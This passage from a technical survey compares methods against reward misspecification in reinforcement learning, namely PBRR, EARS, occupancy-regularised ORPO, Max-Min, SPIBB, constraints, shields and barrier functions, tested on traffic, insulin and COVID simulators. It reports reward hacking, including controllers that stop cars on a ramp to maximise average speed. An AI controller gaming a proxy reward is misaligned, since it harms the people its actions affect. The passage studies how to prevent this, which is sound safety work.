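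Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove two main kinds of guarantee. One limits the total shortfall from the best policy over $T$ rounds to roughly a multiple of $\sqrt{T}$, so the average shortfall per round shrinks as $T$ grows. It applies when the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, and it requires a version of PBRR that sometimes compares the two policies it is most uncertain about instead of using the reference policy. This extra exploration could discover behaviour D in the example above. The researchers left it out of the four main experiments because finding the two policies is intractable with neural networks.

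The researchers checked this guarantee separately on three tiny problems with 729 possible policies each, and the shortfall grew more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$, as predicted. They had to use a smaller margin of uncertainty than the one in the theorem, because the algorithm never rules out any policy if the margin is too large.

The other guarantee covers the version without extra exploration. Once the trained policy stops changing from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy. But the proof assumes that judges never make mistakes, that they compare every trajectory the two policies could produce, and that the corrected reward fits all their answers. It also assumes that they judge by how far each decision fell short of the best one available, whereas the simulated judge used total reward. The experiments met none of these conditions in full, so the guarantee does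 not apply to their results. Even if it did, it would mean very little with an untrained network as the reference policy.

### When training continues for longer

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained new policies on the repaired rewards. These policies did about as well as the originals. With longer training, the COVID policy improved, but performance in the insulin task eventually declined. The repaired insulin reward still contained errors that the shorter training during repair had not exposed.

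They advise training the final policy for the same number of steps as during the repair. This is sensible, but it limits how hard a controller may optimise a repaired reward, so upgrading the controller would require new comparisons.

### Comparing outcomes that never happened

PBRR requires running a bad policy to show people what it does. EARS, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, has two stages, and neither involves running a policy.

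In the first stage, two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, work through a fixed series of prompts to produce the features. They list what people might care about, keep only what can be measured from the available observations, and write each remaining feature as a short program. They also estimate the range each feature's total could take over an episode.

The second stage sets the weights by asking for comparisons between imagined outcomes, which are the random feature totals described earlier. Suppose one outcome has 10 more critical cases and the other has 20 more days of strict lockdown. An official who prefers the extra lockdown has implied that a critical case is at least as bad as two days of lockdown. The next question might set 10 cases against 40 days. Each answer is a linear inequality,

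$$w\cdot(\Phi_1 - \Phi_2) > 0$$

where $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$ hold the feature totals of the better and worse outcomes. EARS looks for pairs on which the weights that fit all earlier answers still disagree. If answers may contain mistakes, it instead trains ten small models and picks the pair on which their predictions vary most.

The search for the nearest admissible reward can include such inequalities, so a hospital could add clinicians' answers to the consistency and evaluability tests. Nobody appears to have tried this combination.

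### How well the resulting rewards match

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues scored each reward with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, where 1 is a perfect match. In one experiment, they gave a language model a description of the goal and had it answer the comparison questions. They compared this with having a language model write the reward directly from the same description. They used two descriptions, one like those a careful person might write and a more detailed one written by a model that had seen the true reward's code.

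| Goal | Written directly: realistic description | Written directly: detailed description | EARS: realistic description | EARS: detailed description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin, health risk | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Insulin, cost of treatment | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| COVID, without political cost | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Highway, flow with safety and comfort | 0.27 | 0.17 | About 0 | 0.20 |
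| Highway, average speed | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

For health risk in the insulin task, a language model with no description of the goal scored 0.16. Adding either of two descriptions didn't improve the score by more than the variation between runs. Descriptions helped with simpler goals, such as average speed, where the model scored 0.67 without one.

The detailed insulin description gives the correct exchange rate between glucose risk and insulin, but describes the risk only as a non-linear function that penalises departures from a target range. The language model therefore had to choose the shape of the curve, which may explain the low score. EARS started from the same description and did much better, perhaps because answering many concrete questions leaves less to decide at once.

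EARS is not reliable for every goal. It failed on the highway goal that combines flow, safe distances and comfort. When the COVID goal included political cost, EARS reached 0.32 with the detailed description, which was better than direct writing but still poor, and neither approach produced a well-aligned reward from the realistic description. A high coefficient shows only that a method captured the stated goal, not that the goal is good. Scores for average speed were high, for example, but that reward led strong controllers to stop cars on the ramp.

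In another experiment, the researchers based the answers on the true reward. The true reward can score only real transitions, not imagined outcomes, so they fitted a substitute judge to its ranking of 500 real trajectories. With 2,000 noisy answers, EARS scored 0.73 and 0.94 on the two COVID goals and 0.74 and 0.71 on the two insulin goals. These scores may be too high, because the researchers calculated them on the same 500 trajectories they had used to fit the judge. The scores in the table don't have this problem, because the language model that answered those questions had only the description.

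The features matter as much as the answers. When EARS used the raw observations instead of the features from the first stage, its insulin scores fell from 0.74 and 0.71 to 0.44 and 0.07. Feature totals also discard timing. Two hours of continuous low blood sugar and 24 separate five-minute dips have the same total time below the threshold, so a person can't express a preference between them unless another feature distinguishes them. The researchers trained no policies on these rewards, so the study doesn't show how a controller would exploit them.

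### What each method requires

| | Inverse reward design | PBRR | EARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | A model of the original setting and of the new one | One in which bad policies can run safely | Not for writing the reward |
| Reference policy | No | Yes, though an untrained network worked in tests | No |
| Human time | Only for writing the proxy | 361 to 6,241 comparisons per round in the tests | 1,000 to 2,000 comparisons in the tests, or a written description |
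| Features | Must be able to express the true reward | A network learns the correction, but the state must record what matters | A small set of measurable totals |
| Main risk | The proxy never worked in its original setting | The proxy underrates the best behaviour | A feature is missing or loses the timing |

PBRR has the strongest evidence of the three for highway driving and insulin dosing, where simulators exist, because its tests measured how the trained policies behaved. A hospital with only past records cannot run a new policy to collect the trajectories PBRR needs. It could use EARS to draft a reward, but would still need to check the resulting policy against the records.

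### Whether people can judge long trajectories

PBRR and EARS both depend on people being able to compare long episodes, but neither study tested this with people. An insulin episode in the PBRR tests lasts 20 days, and a COVID episode lasts more than six months. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), people compared much shorter segments of play.

Short segments are easier to watch, but people may not compare them by total reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people's choices between segments depended more on how good the decisions were. For example, one segment might show a very sick patient receiving excellent treatment, and another a fairly healthy patient receiving careless treatment. If the reward measures health, the second segment has the higher total, but a clinician may well prefer the first. An algorithm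 built on the assumption that the clinician is comparing health would then learn to assign higher reward to being sick.

This is why the researchers chose whole episodes for most of their tasks, although they divided the insulin episodes to save memory. Whole episodes make it harder to tell which decision a person disliked. Even a whole hospital stay reflects both the quality of care and how ill the patient was on arrival, as in Rhee's stroke data. Comparing two courses of treatment for the same patient would solve this, but a simulator would have to generate one of them, or a clinician would have to imagine it.

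EARS reduces a six-month epidemic to a few totals, which a person can read in seconds but may struggle to picture. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose a study with domain experts to test this.

A designer can run a small version of that study before collecting thousands of comparisons. Two clinicians independently judge the same 100 pairs, and each judges some of them again a week later. If each clinician is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 82% of the pairs. If each is right 75% of the time, the level at which PBRR deteriorated in the grid world, they will agree on about 63%. Low agreement suggests that the episodes are too long, that the display leaves out something the clinicians need, or that they have different goals. Even high agreement does not show that the judgements are right, because the clinicians may share a mistake, such as weaning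 patients too late.

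## Keeping the controller close to a reference policy

Sometimes a designer has to train on a reward with known flaws, because nobody can repair it or obtain the comparisons a repair needs. One safeguard is to optimise the reward but penalise the new policy for moving away from one that people already trust. This leaves the reward unchanged and restricts the policy, unlike the consistency test in the admissible-set method, which restricts the reward. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan develop this approach in *Correlated Proxies*, first posted in 2024.

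### Rewards that agree only in familiar situations

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers usually picture some typical behaviour and choose a proxy that tracks the goal under that behaviour. They therefore call a reward a correlated proxy if its correlation $r$ with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that a reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

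This standard is easier to meet than the one in the definition of a misspecified reward, which compares the policy with the best achievable policy. A policy that beats the reference policy but falls short of the best is not hacking, even though its reward is misspecified.

The highway merge shows why the correlation fails. Under a standard model of human driving, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes, so average speed is a correlated proxy. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp for good, so that situation has almost no influence on the correlation, however much the two rewards disagree about it. Training then leads the controller to stop there because the proxy reward is high. Pan and colleagues reported a negative correlation for average speed, but they measured it on controllers in training, not on a model of human drivers.

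### A lower bound on the true reward

To measure how far a new policy has moved, let $d_\pi(s,a)$ be the share of its time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, with later steps discounted. This is the policy's occupancy measure. The chi-squared divergence between two policies is

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\big(d_{\text{new}}(s,a) - d_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\big)^2}{d_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}$$

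Dividing by $d_{\text{ref}}$ makes the divergence increase sharply when the new policy spends much of its time in situations the reference policy rarely encounters. Suppose the new policy spends all its time in a set of situations that makes up half of the reference policy's time, and keeps their relative proportions the same. The divergence is then 1. If the set makes up a fifth of the reference policy's time, the divergence is 4, and if it makes up a thousandth, the divergence is 999.

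Let $I_{\text{true}}$ and $I_{\text{proxy}}$ be the new policy's improvement over the reference policy under each reward. Both are averages per step, in units of that reward's standard deviation under the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$I_{\text{true}} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\Big(I_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

To prove the bound, we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, then subtract $r$ times the true reward from the proxy. Under that policy, the remainder is uncorrelated with the true reward and has variance $1-r^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, switching policies can change the remainder's average by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. The proxy improvement therefore exceeds $r$ times the true improvement by at most that amount, which rearranges to the bound.

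With a correlation of 0.6, the square root of $1-r^2$ is 0.8. Two made-up policies then compare as follows:

| Divergence $\chi^2$ | Proxy improvement | Lower bound on true improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | (0.9 − 0.8) / 0.6 = +0.17 |
| 4 | 1.4 | (1.4 − 1.6) / 0.6 = −0.33 |

The policy with the better proxy score might be worse than the reference policy, while the more modest one is certain to be better.

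The guarantee is demanding because the proxy improvement can never exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. At this correlation, a policy must achieve more than 80% of the largest proxy improvement possible at its divergence for the bound to be positive. The threshold is 44% at a correlation of 0.9 and 95% at 0.3. For some decision processes, no policy gets a positive bound, although policies better than the reference exist.

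Even then, maximising the bound exactly would avoid reward hacking, because the reference policy scores zero. This holds only if the designer knows $r$ and the new policy does only things that the reference policy sometimes does.

### Limiting actions or limiting visits

A simpler limit compares the two policies' action probabilities in each state. Developers of language models commonly use this kind of limit when they train on human feedback. They usually treat each reply as a single decision, so limiting actions and limiting visits are equivalent. In longer tasks, however, a small change in action can lead to very different states.

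Suppose a car on a ramp decides each second whether to stop, and once stopped it never moves again. The reference policy stops with a probability of 0.1% each second and the new policy with 1%, so their action probabilities never differ by more than one percentage point. After 200 seconds, the car has an 18% chance of having stopped under the reference policy and an 87% chance under the new one. A limit on the difference in action probabilities can miss this because it measures only the small change each second, whereas a limit on the difference in how often the car visits each state accounts for the car being stationary most of the time.

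Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no limit from a broad family based on action probabilities can rule out reward hacking in every case. Their counterexample, which works like the ramp, has a policy that doubles its chance of permanently leaving a good state. They also found the effect in the insulin simulator, where a policy that tended to give slightly less insulin than the reference policy ended up with glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

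The choice of divergence also matters. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual alternative to chi-squared, averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities, so it grows more slowly as a policy narrows. When a policy goes from covering half of the reference policy's situations to covering a thousandth, KL divergence rises only from 0.69 to 6.9, while the square root of chi-squared, which the bound uses, rises from 1 to 32.

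### Results for traffic, insulin and COVID

Nobody can calculate occupancy measures directly in a large simulator. Laidlaw and colleagues instead train a second neural network, called a discriminator, to tell the two policies' states and actions apart. Its output estimates the ratio $d_{\text{new}}/d_{\text{ref}}$. Their algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), repeats four steps:

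1. Run both policies and collect trajectories.
2. Train the discriminator on them.
3. Subtract a penalty from the proxy reward wherever the estimated ratio is high.
4. Update the new policy on the adjusted reward.

They tested it on three of the simulators that Pan and colleagues had used, with a reference policy that imitated an existing controller in each. The traffic policy imitated the model of human driving, the insulin policy imitated a conventional feedback controller that the simulator's designers had tuned, and the COVID policy imitated a mixture of hand-written strategies and ones that governments had used. As in the PBRR tests, the insulin proxy was the cost of treatment.

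The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with the best penalty strength for each method. Values closer to zero are better.

| | Traffic (thousands) | Insulin (thousands) | COVID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.26 |
| Proxy, no limit | −57.38 | −599.0 | −29.57 |
| Proxy, limit on actions ($\chi^2$) | −1.29 | −74.8 | −12.29 |
| Proxy, limit on states and actions visited ($\chi^2$) | −1.15 | −47.6 | −11.17 |
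| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | −2.65 |

Without a limit, the controller was far worse than the reference policy in all three tasks. Limiting visits achieved about 85% of the possible improvement for traffic and insulin. Limiting actions was nearly as good for traffic, but for insulin and COVID it did little more than reproduce the reference policy.

The COVID result shows how a weak reference policy can restrict improvement. Limiting visits achieved only 11% of the possible improvement, and the best variant, which used KL divergence and counted only states, achieved 21%. The much better policies evidently behave too differently from past strategies for the limit to allow them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues designed PBRR for cases like this, where no high-performing reference policy is available.

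### Setting the strength of the limit

In practice, the limit is a penalty of $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$ on the proxy reward. The theorem's recommended value is $\lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy. A designer can measure $\sigma$ but not $r$, which depends on the unknown true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of penalty strengths and reported the one with the highest true reward, which is possible only in an experiment where the true reward is known.

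Their full results show how much depends on it. Dividing each penalty by $\sigma$ puts the tasks on a common scale:

| Penalty $\lambda/\sigma$ | Correlation that would justify it | Traffic (thousands) | Insulin (thousands) | COVID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.9998 | −58.21 | −127.0 | −11.17 |
| 0.05 | 0.999 | −54.35 | −93.3 | −11.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | −1.35 | −55.2 | −12.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | −1.15 | −47.5 | −12.18 |
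| 0.5 | 0.87 | −1.38 | −50.9 | −12.34 |
| 1 | 0 | −1.85 | −113.3 | −12.20 |
| Reference policy | | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.26 |

The best setting for COVID works very badly for traffic. A designer who assumed a correlation of 0.87 would get most of the possible improvement for traffic and insulin but none for COVID. For traffic, a weak penalty is much more dangerous than a strong one. At a penalty of 0.1, the median of the five runs looks fine, but the runs varied so widely that at least one must have gone badly wrong.

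A very strong penalty isn't always safe either. In theory it should make the policy match the reference, but for insulin the strongest penalty produced a policy that performed much worse than the reference. A likely cause is error in the discriminator's estimates, which a large penalty magnifies.

If the designer learned the proxy from ratings, those ratings give some information about $r$. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the learned reward's mean squared error under the reference policy is at most 20% of the true reward's variance, the correlation is at least 0.8. For a handwritten reward, a designer could start with a strong penalty, weaken it in small steps and inspect several training runs at each step.

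### Preparing for the worst correlated reward

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) found that ORPO's policies still visited situations the reference policy rarely or never reached. They traced this to the discriminator, which received too few updates in each round to estimate the ratios well. Training the discriminator for longer greatly reduced these visits.

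They also propose a different objective. Their method, Max-Min, considers every reward whose correlation with the proxy is $r$ and maximises the policy's value under the worst of them. Huang and colleagues used the same worst-case idea for rewards consistent with an expert. In the notation used above, the worst case gives

$$I_{\text{true}} \ \ge\ r\,I_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - I_{\text{proxy}}^2}$$

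For the two made-up policies, this raises the lower bounds from 0.17 to 0.19 and from −0.33 to −0.30. The older and sharper bounds are both zero when $I_{\text{proxy}} = \sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. The sharper bound can therefore change which policy looks best, but it cannot prove that a policy improves on the reference when the older bound fails to.

Liu and colleagues report that Max-Min beat ORPO on worst-case reward and stayed competitive on true reward. The first result is unsurprising because Max-Min trains on the worst case. The scores also omit the most dangerous behaviour, because they leave out trajectories that entered situations the reference policy never visited, where the worst-case reward has no lower limit. Liu and colleagues separately report how much time policies spent in those situations.

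Liu and colleagues got better evidence from a broader test on traffic and COVID. They drew 1,000 sets of reward weights at each of several correlations and scored the trained policies on all of them. Max-Min had the highest average score and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations.

When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, a variant of the method finds the worst weights, from which a designer can see which features the policy is exploiting. The variant did less well when the test used features that were missing in training.

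Liu and colleagues chose $r$ without the true reward by picking the value whose policy had the best worst-case score. This gave 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for COVID and 0.9 for insulin. But the worst case depends on the assumed correlation, and they acknowledge that when the real correlation is unknown, it is unclear which worst-case score is meaningful.

### Copying past practice where records are few

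ORPO has to run the new policy, so a hospital with only batch data cannot use it. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) presents SPIBB, a method for batch data. SPIBB counts how often each action appears in each state. Where the count is below a threshold, the new policy copies the reference policy's probability for that action. It gives all the remaining probability to the best of the actions that meet the threshold.

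Suppose 1,000 records describe patients in the same state, and the threshold is 20:

| Treatment | Records | Estimated value | Clinicians | Ordinary batch learning | SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 300 | 7 | 30% | 0% | 99% |
| C | 190 | 6 | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| D | 10 | 9 | 1% | 100% | 1% |

Ordinary batch learning gives everyone treatment D based on data from ten patients. SPIBB gives D as rarely as before and moves everyone else to B. A variant can also reduce the use of an action with few records if its estimated value is low, but can never increase the use of such an action. If D's estimated value were 2, this variant would stop using it.

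Laroche and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the SPIBB policy falls short of the reference policy by at most a stated margin. The margin is far too wide to be useful at the thresholds they tested. In their grid world, which has 25 states and four actions, no policy can be worth more than 1, but the main term of the margin is more than 100 with a threshold of 20 and 95% confidence.

The experiments are more encouraging. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets for the grid world and measured the average performance of the worst 1% of trained policies. Ordinary batch learning sometimes produced terrible policies even from large datasets, because the reference policy took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice. With SPIBB, even the worst 1% matched or beat the reference policy on average, except with a low threshold and only ten trajectories. The variant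 did even better, although it has no guarantee.

SPIBB needs the reference policy's action probabilities, which hospitals do not record. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) extends SPIBB's proofs to a reference policy estimated from the same records. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) reports a variant that was safer and performed better on average in its experiments.

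SPIBB protects against errors in the estimated values, but it assumes the reward is correct. As records accumulate, fewer actions fall below the threshold and the policy moves towards the one that maximizes the proxy reward. A designer who doubts the reward therefore needs a limit that doesn't loosen as the records grow.

Copying past practice also preserves its faults. In randomly generated decision problems with a poor reference policy and few records, SPIBB was too cautious, and ordinary batch learning did better on average and in the worst runs. *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications* (Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) describes the same danger in diabetes and sepsis records, where poor treatments can outnumber good ones. A method that heavily penalises unfamiliar actions may keep recommending the common treatment even when a rarer one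 is better.

To address this, they resample the records so that rare treatments appear more often in training. They report better expected outcomes than with either standard care or the same method without resampling, but these are off-policy estimates, not results from treated patients. Resampling adds no new patients, so a rare treatment that succeeded by chance will still look better than it is.

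## Ruling out forbidden actions with constraints and formal specifications

A controller that stays close to past practice can still do something dangerous, because clinicians may do it too. *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* cites evidence that only about 37–42% of patients receive ventilation that follows lung-protection guidelines. A designer who already knows that an action is dangerous can either penalise the harm in the reward or forbid the action.

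### What a penalty permits

When a reward function penalises a harm, training favours any action whose risk of that harm is below the action's gain divided by the penalty. Suppose an action earns 2 points and has a 1% risk of a harm with a penalty of 100. The expected penalty is 1 point, so the action gains 1 point on average and training favours it. Raising the penalty to 1,000 makes the expected penalty 10 points, and training avoids the action. But this only lowers the risk threshold from 2% to 0.2%, so training still favours an action that earns 2 points with a 0.1% risk, because its expected penalty is 1 point.

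Small risks add up when a controller acts often. An insulin controller that decides every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. If each decision carried an independent 0.1% risk of harm, the patient would have a 25% chance of being harmed each day.

An infinite penalty doesn't help either. Every policy with any chance of causing the harm would score minus infinity, so a one-in-a-billion risk would be rated the same as certain harm.

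A finite penalty is right for many harms. For example, a car cannot be driven with no risk of a crash. Other harms call for a firm rule, such as never giving a drug to a patient with a known severe allergy to it. Zhao argues that such exclusions should not appear only as large negative rewards, because optimisation can produce a controller that violates them when the reward gained outweighs the penalty. A designer can still include a penalty to help the controller learn to avoid the forbidden action, as long as a separate rule enforces the ban.

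One rule for insulin dosing is that blood glucose must not fall below 70 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre), the usual threshold for hypoglycaemia. A designer can limit the average time glucose spends below this threshold, block doses that could push glucose below it, or design a controller that provably keeps glucose above it.

### Limiting the average harm

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost $C$ and a limit $d$ to the usual model:

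$$\text{maximise } E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C_t\Big] \le d$$

For the insulin rule, the cost could be 1 for every reading below 70 and 0 for every other reading. A common way to train the controller is to maximise $R - \lambda C$, raising $\lambda$ when the average cost is above the limit and lowering it when the average is below. The designer chooses how much harm to allow, and the algorithm finds the $\lambda$ that keeps harm to that level. Clinicians may find it easier to state an acceptable amount of time below 70 than to decide how heavily to weigh hypoglycaemia against other outcomes.

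The limit applies only to the average. Ignoring discounting, a limit of 1% of the time is met if every patient spends about 14 minutes a day below 70, but also if one patient in twenty spends nearly five hours a day there and the others spend none. Zhao notes that limits on expected cost may not be enough when a rare violation is severe, and that some uses may need limits on individual actions and a clinician with authority over the controller.

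A control problem described as "constrained" may also handle some dangers through penalties rather than limits. *VentAgent* (2026) describes ventilation for acute respiratory distress syndrome as a constrained decision process and tests it in a physiology simulator. Clinical limits bound the six ventilator settings the controller can adjust, but its objective protects the lungs by penalizing mechanical power and two measures of pressure. Unless a separate limit also covers these quantities, the controller can trade lung protection against its other goals.

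### Constraints on patients not seen in training

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tested whether a constraint learned on one patient protects others. The simulator covers type 1 diabetes and type 2 diabetes with and without an insulin pump. The controller recommends insulin doses and meals, and the simulated patient doesn't always follow the advice. The cost function combines a predicted glucose risk, which weights hypoglycaemia more heavily, with penalties for treating too often.

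For each type of diabetes and each of three age groups, Kwon and colleagues trained eight constrained algorithms on a single patient. They then tested the policies on other patients for seven simulated days, compared with one day in training. The main measure was time in range, the percentage of time with glucose between 70 and 180. The last three columns of the table give the change when they added a shield, a filter on the controller's actions:

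| Algorithm | Training patient | Unseen patients | Shield, type 1 | Shield, type 2 with pump | Shield, type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3 | 76.7 | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| CUP | 89.4 | 77.7 | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1 | 75.4 | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 |
| CRPO | 84.9 | 74.5 | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
| PCPO | 36.7 | 38.8 | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3 | 75.2 | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
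| RCPO | 83.0 | 74.1 | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8 | 74.4 | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 |

The study's standard was more than 80% of time in range and a risk index below 5. Seven of the eight algorithms met both criteria on the training patients, but none met either on the unseen patients. Training on one patient per group is a severe test, and a more varied set of patients would probably narrow the gap. Still, satisfying a constraint in training is weak evidence that an algorithm will satisfy it for a patient whose body responds differently.

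### Blocking actions with a shield

A shield checks each action before it takes effect, whatever reward the controller learned from. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, build one from a rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. It adds operators such as G (always), F (eventually) and X (at the next step) to ordinary logic. The insulin rule becomes

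$$G\,(\text{glucose} \ge 70)$$

A weaker rule would be $G\,(\text{glucose} < 70 \rightarrow \text{no dose})$, which forbids insulin only once the patient's glucose is low. Insulin from earlier doses keeps working, so this rule cannot prevent the low. The method covers safety rules, for which any violation shows up after a finite time. "Glucose eventually returns to range" is not a safety rule, because it could still come true no matter how long the patient has waited.

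Building the shield takes four steps:

1. Translate the rule into a small automaton that records whether a violation has occurred.
2. Combine it with a coarse model that includes everything the patient's body might do in response to each action.
3. Treat the result as a game in which the body always responds in the worst possible way, and find the states from which the controller can keep the rule forever.
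4. Block any action that could take the patient out of those states.

Suppose each unit of insulin lowers glucose by 20 to 40 mg/dL in total, and nothing else lowers it. The shield must assume 40, and it must count the units that are still working:

| Glucose | Units still active | Largest dose permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 2 |
| 150 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | No safe option, since glucose may already fall to 60 |

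The shield has to act early enough to keep the patient from reaching the state in the last row. Alshiekh and colleagues compare this to a car that has to brake long before it reaches a cliff.

The shield can act before the controller, giving it a list of safe actions to choose from, or after it, checking the chosen action and replacing it if it is unsafe. Either way, it works during and after training and intervenes only when an action could break the rule. For example, at a glucose of 150 with no active insulin, the controller can choose 0, 1 or 2 units.

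The guarantee holds only if the coarse model includes everything the real patient might do. If one unit can lower a particular patient's glucose by 60, the permitted two units could take that patient from 150 to 30. A more cautious model would prevent this but would also block doses that most patients need.

### Shields that predict

Kwon and colleagues replace the worst-case model with a neural network that predicts each patient's glucose from recent readings. The network adapts to a new patient by combining several learned patterns of response. Their shield pairs the policy's most probable doses with possible meals and penalises any combination that brings predicted glucose below 80.

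The 10-point margin above 70 allows for errors in prediction. Suppose that, for any action, the probability that the network overestimates glucose by more than 10 at some point in the prediction period is at most $\alpha$. Kwon and colleagues conclude that a permitted action then keeps glucose at 70 or above with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

The assumption supports a weaker conclusion, that dangerous actions seldom get past the shield. Suppose a dose always causes a low, and the network fails to predict the low one time in a hundred. The network satisfies the assumption with $\alpha = 1\%$, but every time the shield permits that dose, the patient has a low. The calculation also covers only one decision and a limited period after it, not a whole day of decisions.

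The shield in the experiments was also less strict than the one in the theorem: it made risky actions less likely but did not rule them out. Kwon and colleagues switched it off when glucose was between 60 and 80, because small errors in that range led to repeated, unnecessary corrections. Below 60, a fixed rule blocked insulin and gave carbohydrate.

Even so, the shield increased time in range in 22 of the 24 combinations in the table. The reported average gain for type 1 diabetes is 6.08 points, but the eight changes in the study's table average 4.5, or about 6.1 without the two algorithms that got slightly worse. For type 2 diabetes without a pump, glucose became more variable with three of the algorithms, although time in range rose.

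These gains come from the same simulator that produced the predictor's training data. Kwon and colleagues warn that an unannounced meal or acute stress could make the predictions wrong.

### Safe sets and barrier functions

Control theory usually describes the patient with differential equations instead of a list of discrete states. Reachability analysis starts from the forbidden region, which here is glucose below 70. It then works backwards to find every state from which some disturbance could push the patient into that region, whatever the controller does. The remaining states form a safe set. A controller that always keeps the patient inside this set satisfies the rule, provided the equations and the limits on disturbances are right.

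A barrier function $h$ is a way of staying inside a safe set without recalculating it at every moment. It is positive inside the set and zero at the edge, and the controller may use only actions for which

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. If $h$ starts positive, it can never fall faster than exponential decay, so it never reaches zero. For example, let $h$ be glucose minus 70 and $\alpha$ be 1 per hour. At a glucose of 130, the level may fall by up to 60 mg/dL per hour, but at 80 it may fall by only 10 mg/dL per hour.

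This simple barrier doesn't work for insulin, because a dose given now does not affect how fast glucose is falling now. In a standard three-equation description of diabetes, the Bergman minimal model, insulin first enters the blood, then reaches the tissues, and only then lowers glucose:

$$\dot G = -S_G G - X(G+G_b) + D, \qquad \dot X = -P_2X + P_3I, \qquad \dot I = -n(I+I_b) + u/V$$

Here $G$ is glucose relative to its baseline $G_b$, $X$ is the action of insulin in the tissues, $I$ is insulin in the blood relative to its baseline $I_b$, $D$ is the effect of a meal and $u$ is the dose rate. The other letters are constants for each patient. The dose rate appears only in the third equation, so a limit on $\dot G$ alone does not restrict $u$.

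*Glycemic Safety Tube* (Singh, Basu and colleagues, 2026) handles the delay in three stages. The controller uses glucose to set a target for insulin action, uses that target to set one for insulin in the blood, and then chooses a dose to reach the second target. The paper proves that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL if the patient's constants and the meals stay within known bounds and six inequalities hold.

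The lower glucose limit is difficult to enforce because the pump cannot take insulin back. Once the pump stops, the body's own tendency to restore glucose must be stronger than the effect of the remaining insulin. With a baseline of 80 and the study's average constants, the remaining insulin action must be below $0.028 \times 10/70 = 0.004$ per minute.

Another inequality requires the target for insulin action to change by less than $0.025 \times 0.004 = 0.0001$ per minute in each minute. In the single-patient test, a 70-gram lunch raised glucose to about 167. At that peak, the first equation implies a meal effect of at least 2.4 mg/dL per minute, so the target's maximum must be at least 0.0135. The target climbs from zero to its maximum as glucose rises from 125 to 180, so glucose would have to take more than two hours to cross that range. Many meals raise glucose faster, so the theorem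 may not cover all the conditions in which the controller succeeded.

### When the patient model changes

Singh and colleagues simulated three-day periods with unannounced meals. On two patients described by the Bergman model, their controller kept glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL all the time, as did a standard predictive controller that had no such proof. A simpler controller with a barrier function kept glucose in range 96.9% and 98.5% of the time, and glucose went above 180 but never below 70. With another method, the second patient's glucose was below 70 for 35% of the time. That patient's insulin sensitivity was three times what the method assumed.

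The controller also stayed in range in all 300 simulations with varied patients and meals, but those simulations used the same three equations as the proof. In a more detailed simulator with 13 state variables and six virtual patients, average time in range was 99.7% without meals and 93.4% with three meals a day. The remaining 6.6% is about 95 minutes a day above 180. None of the six patients fell below 70.

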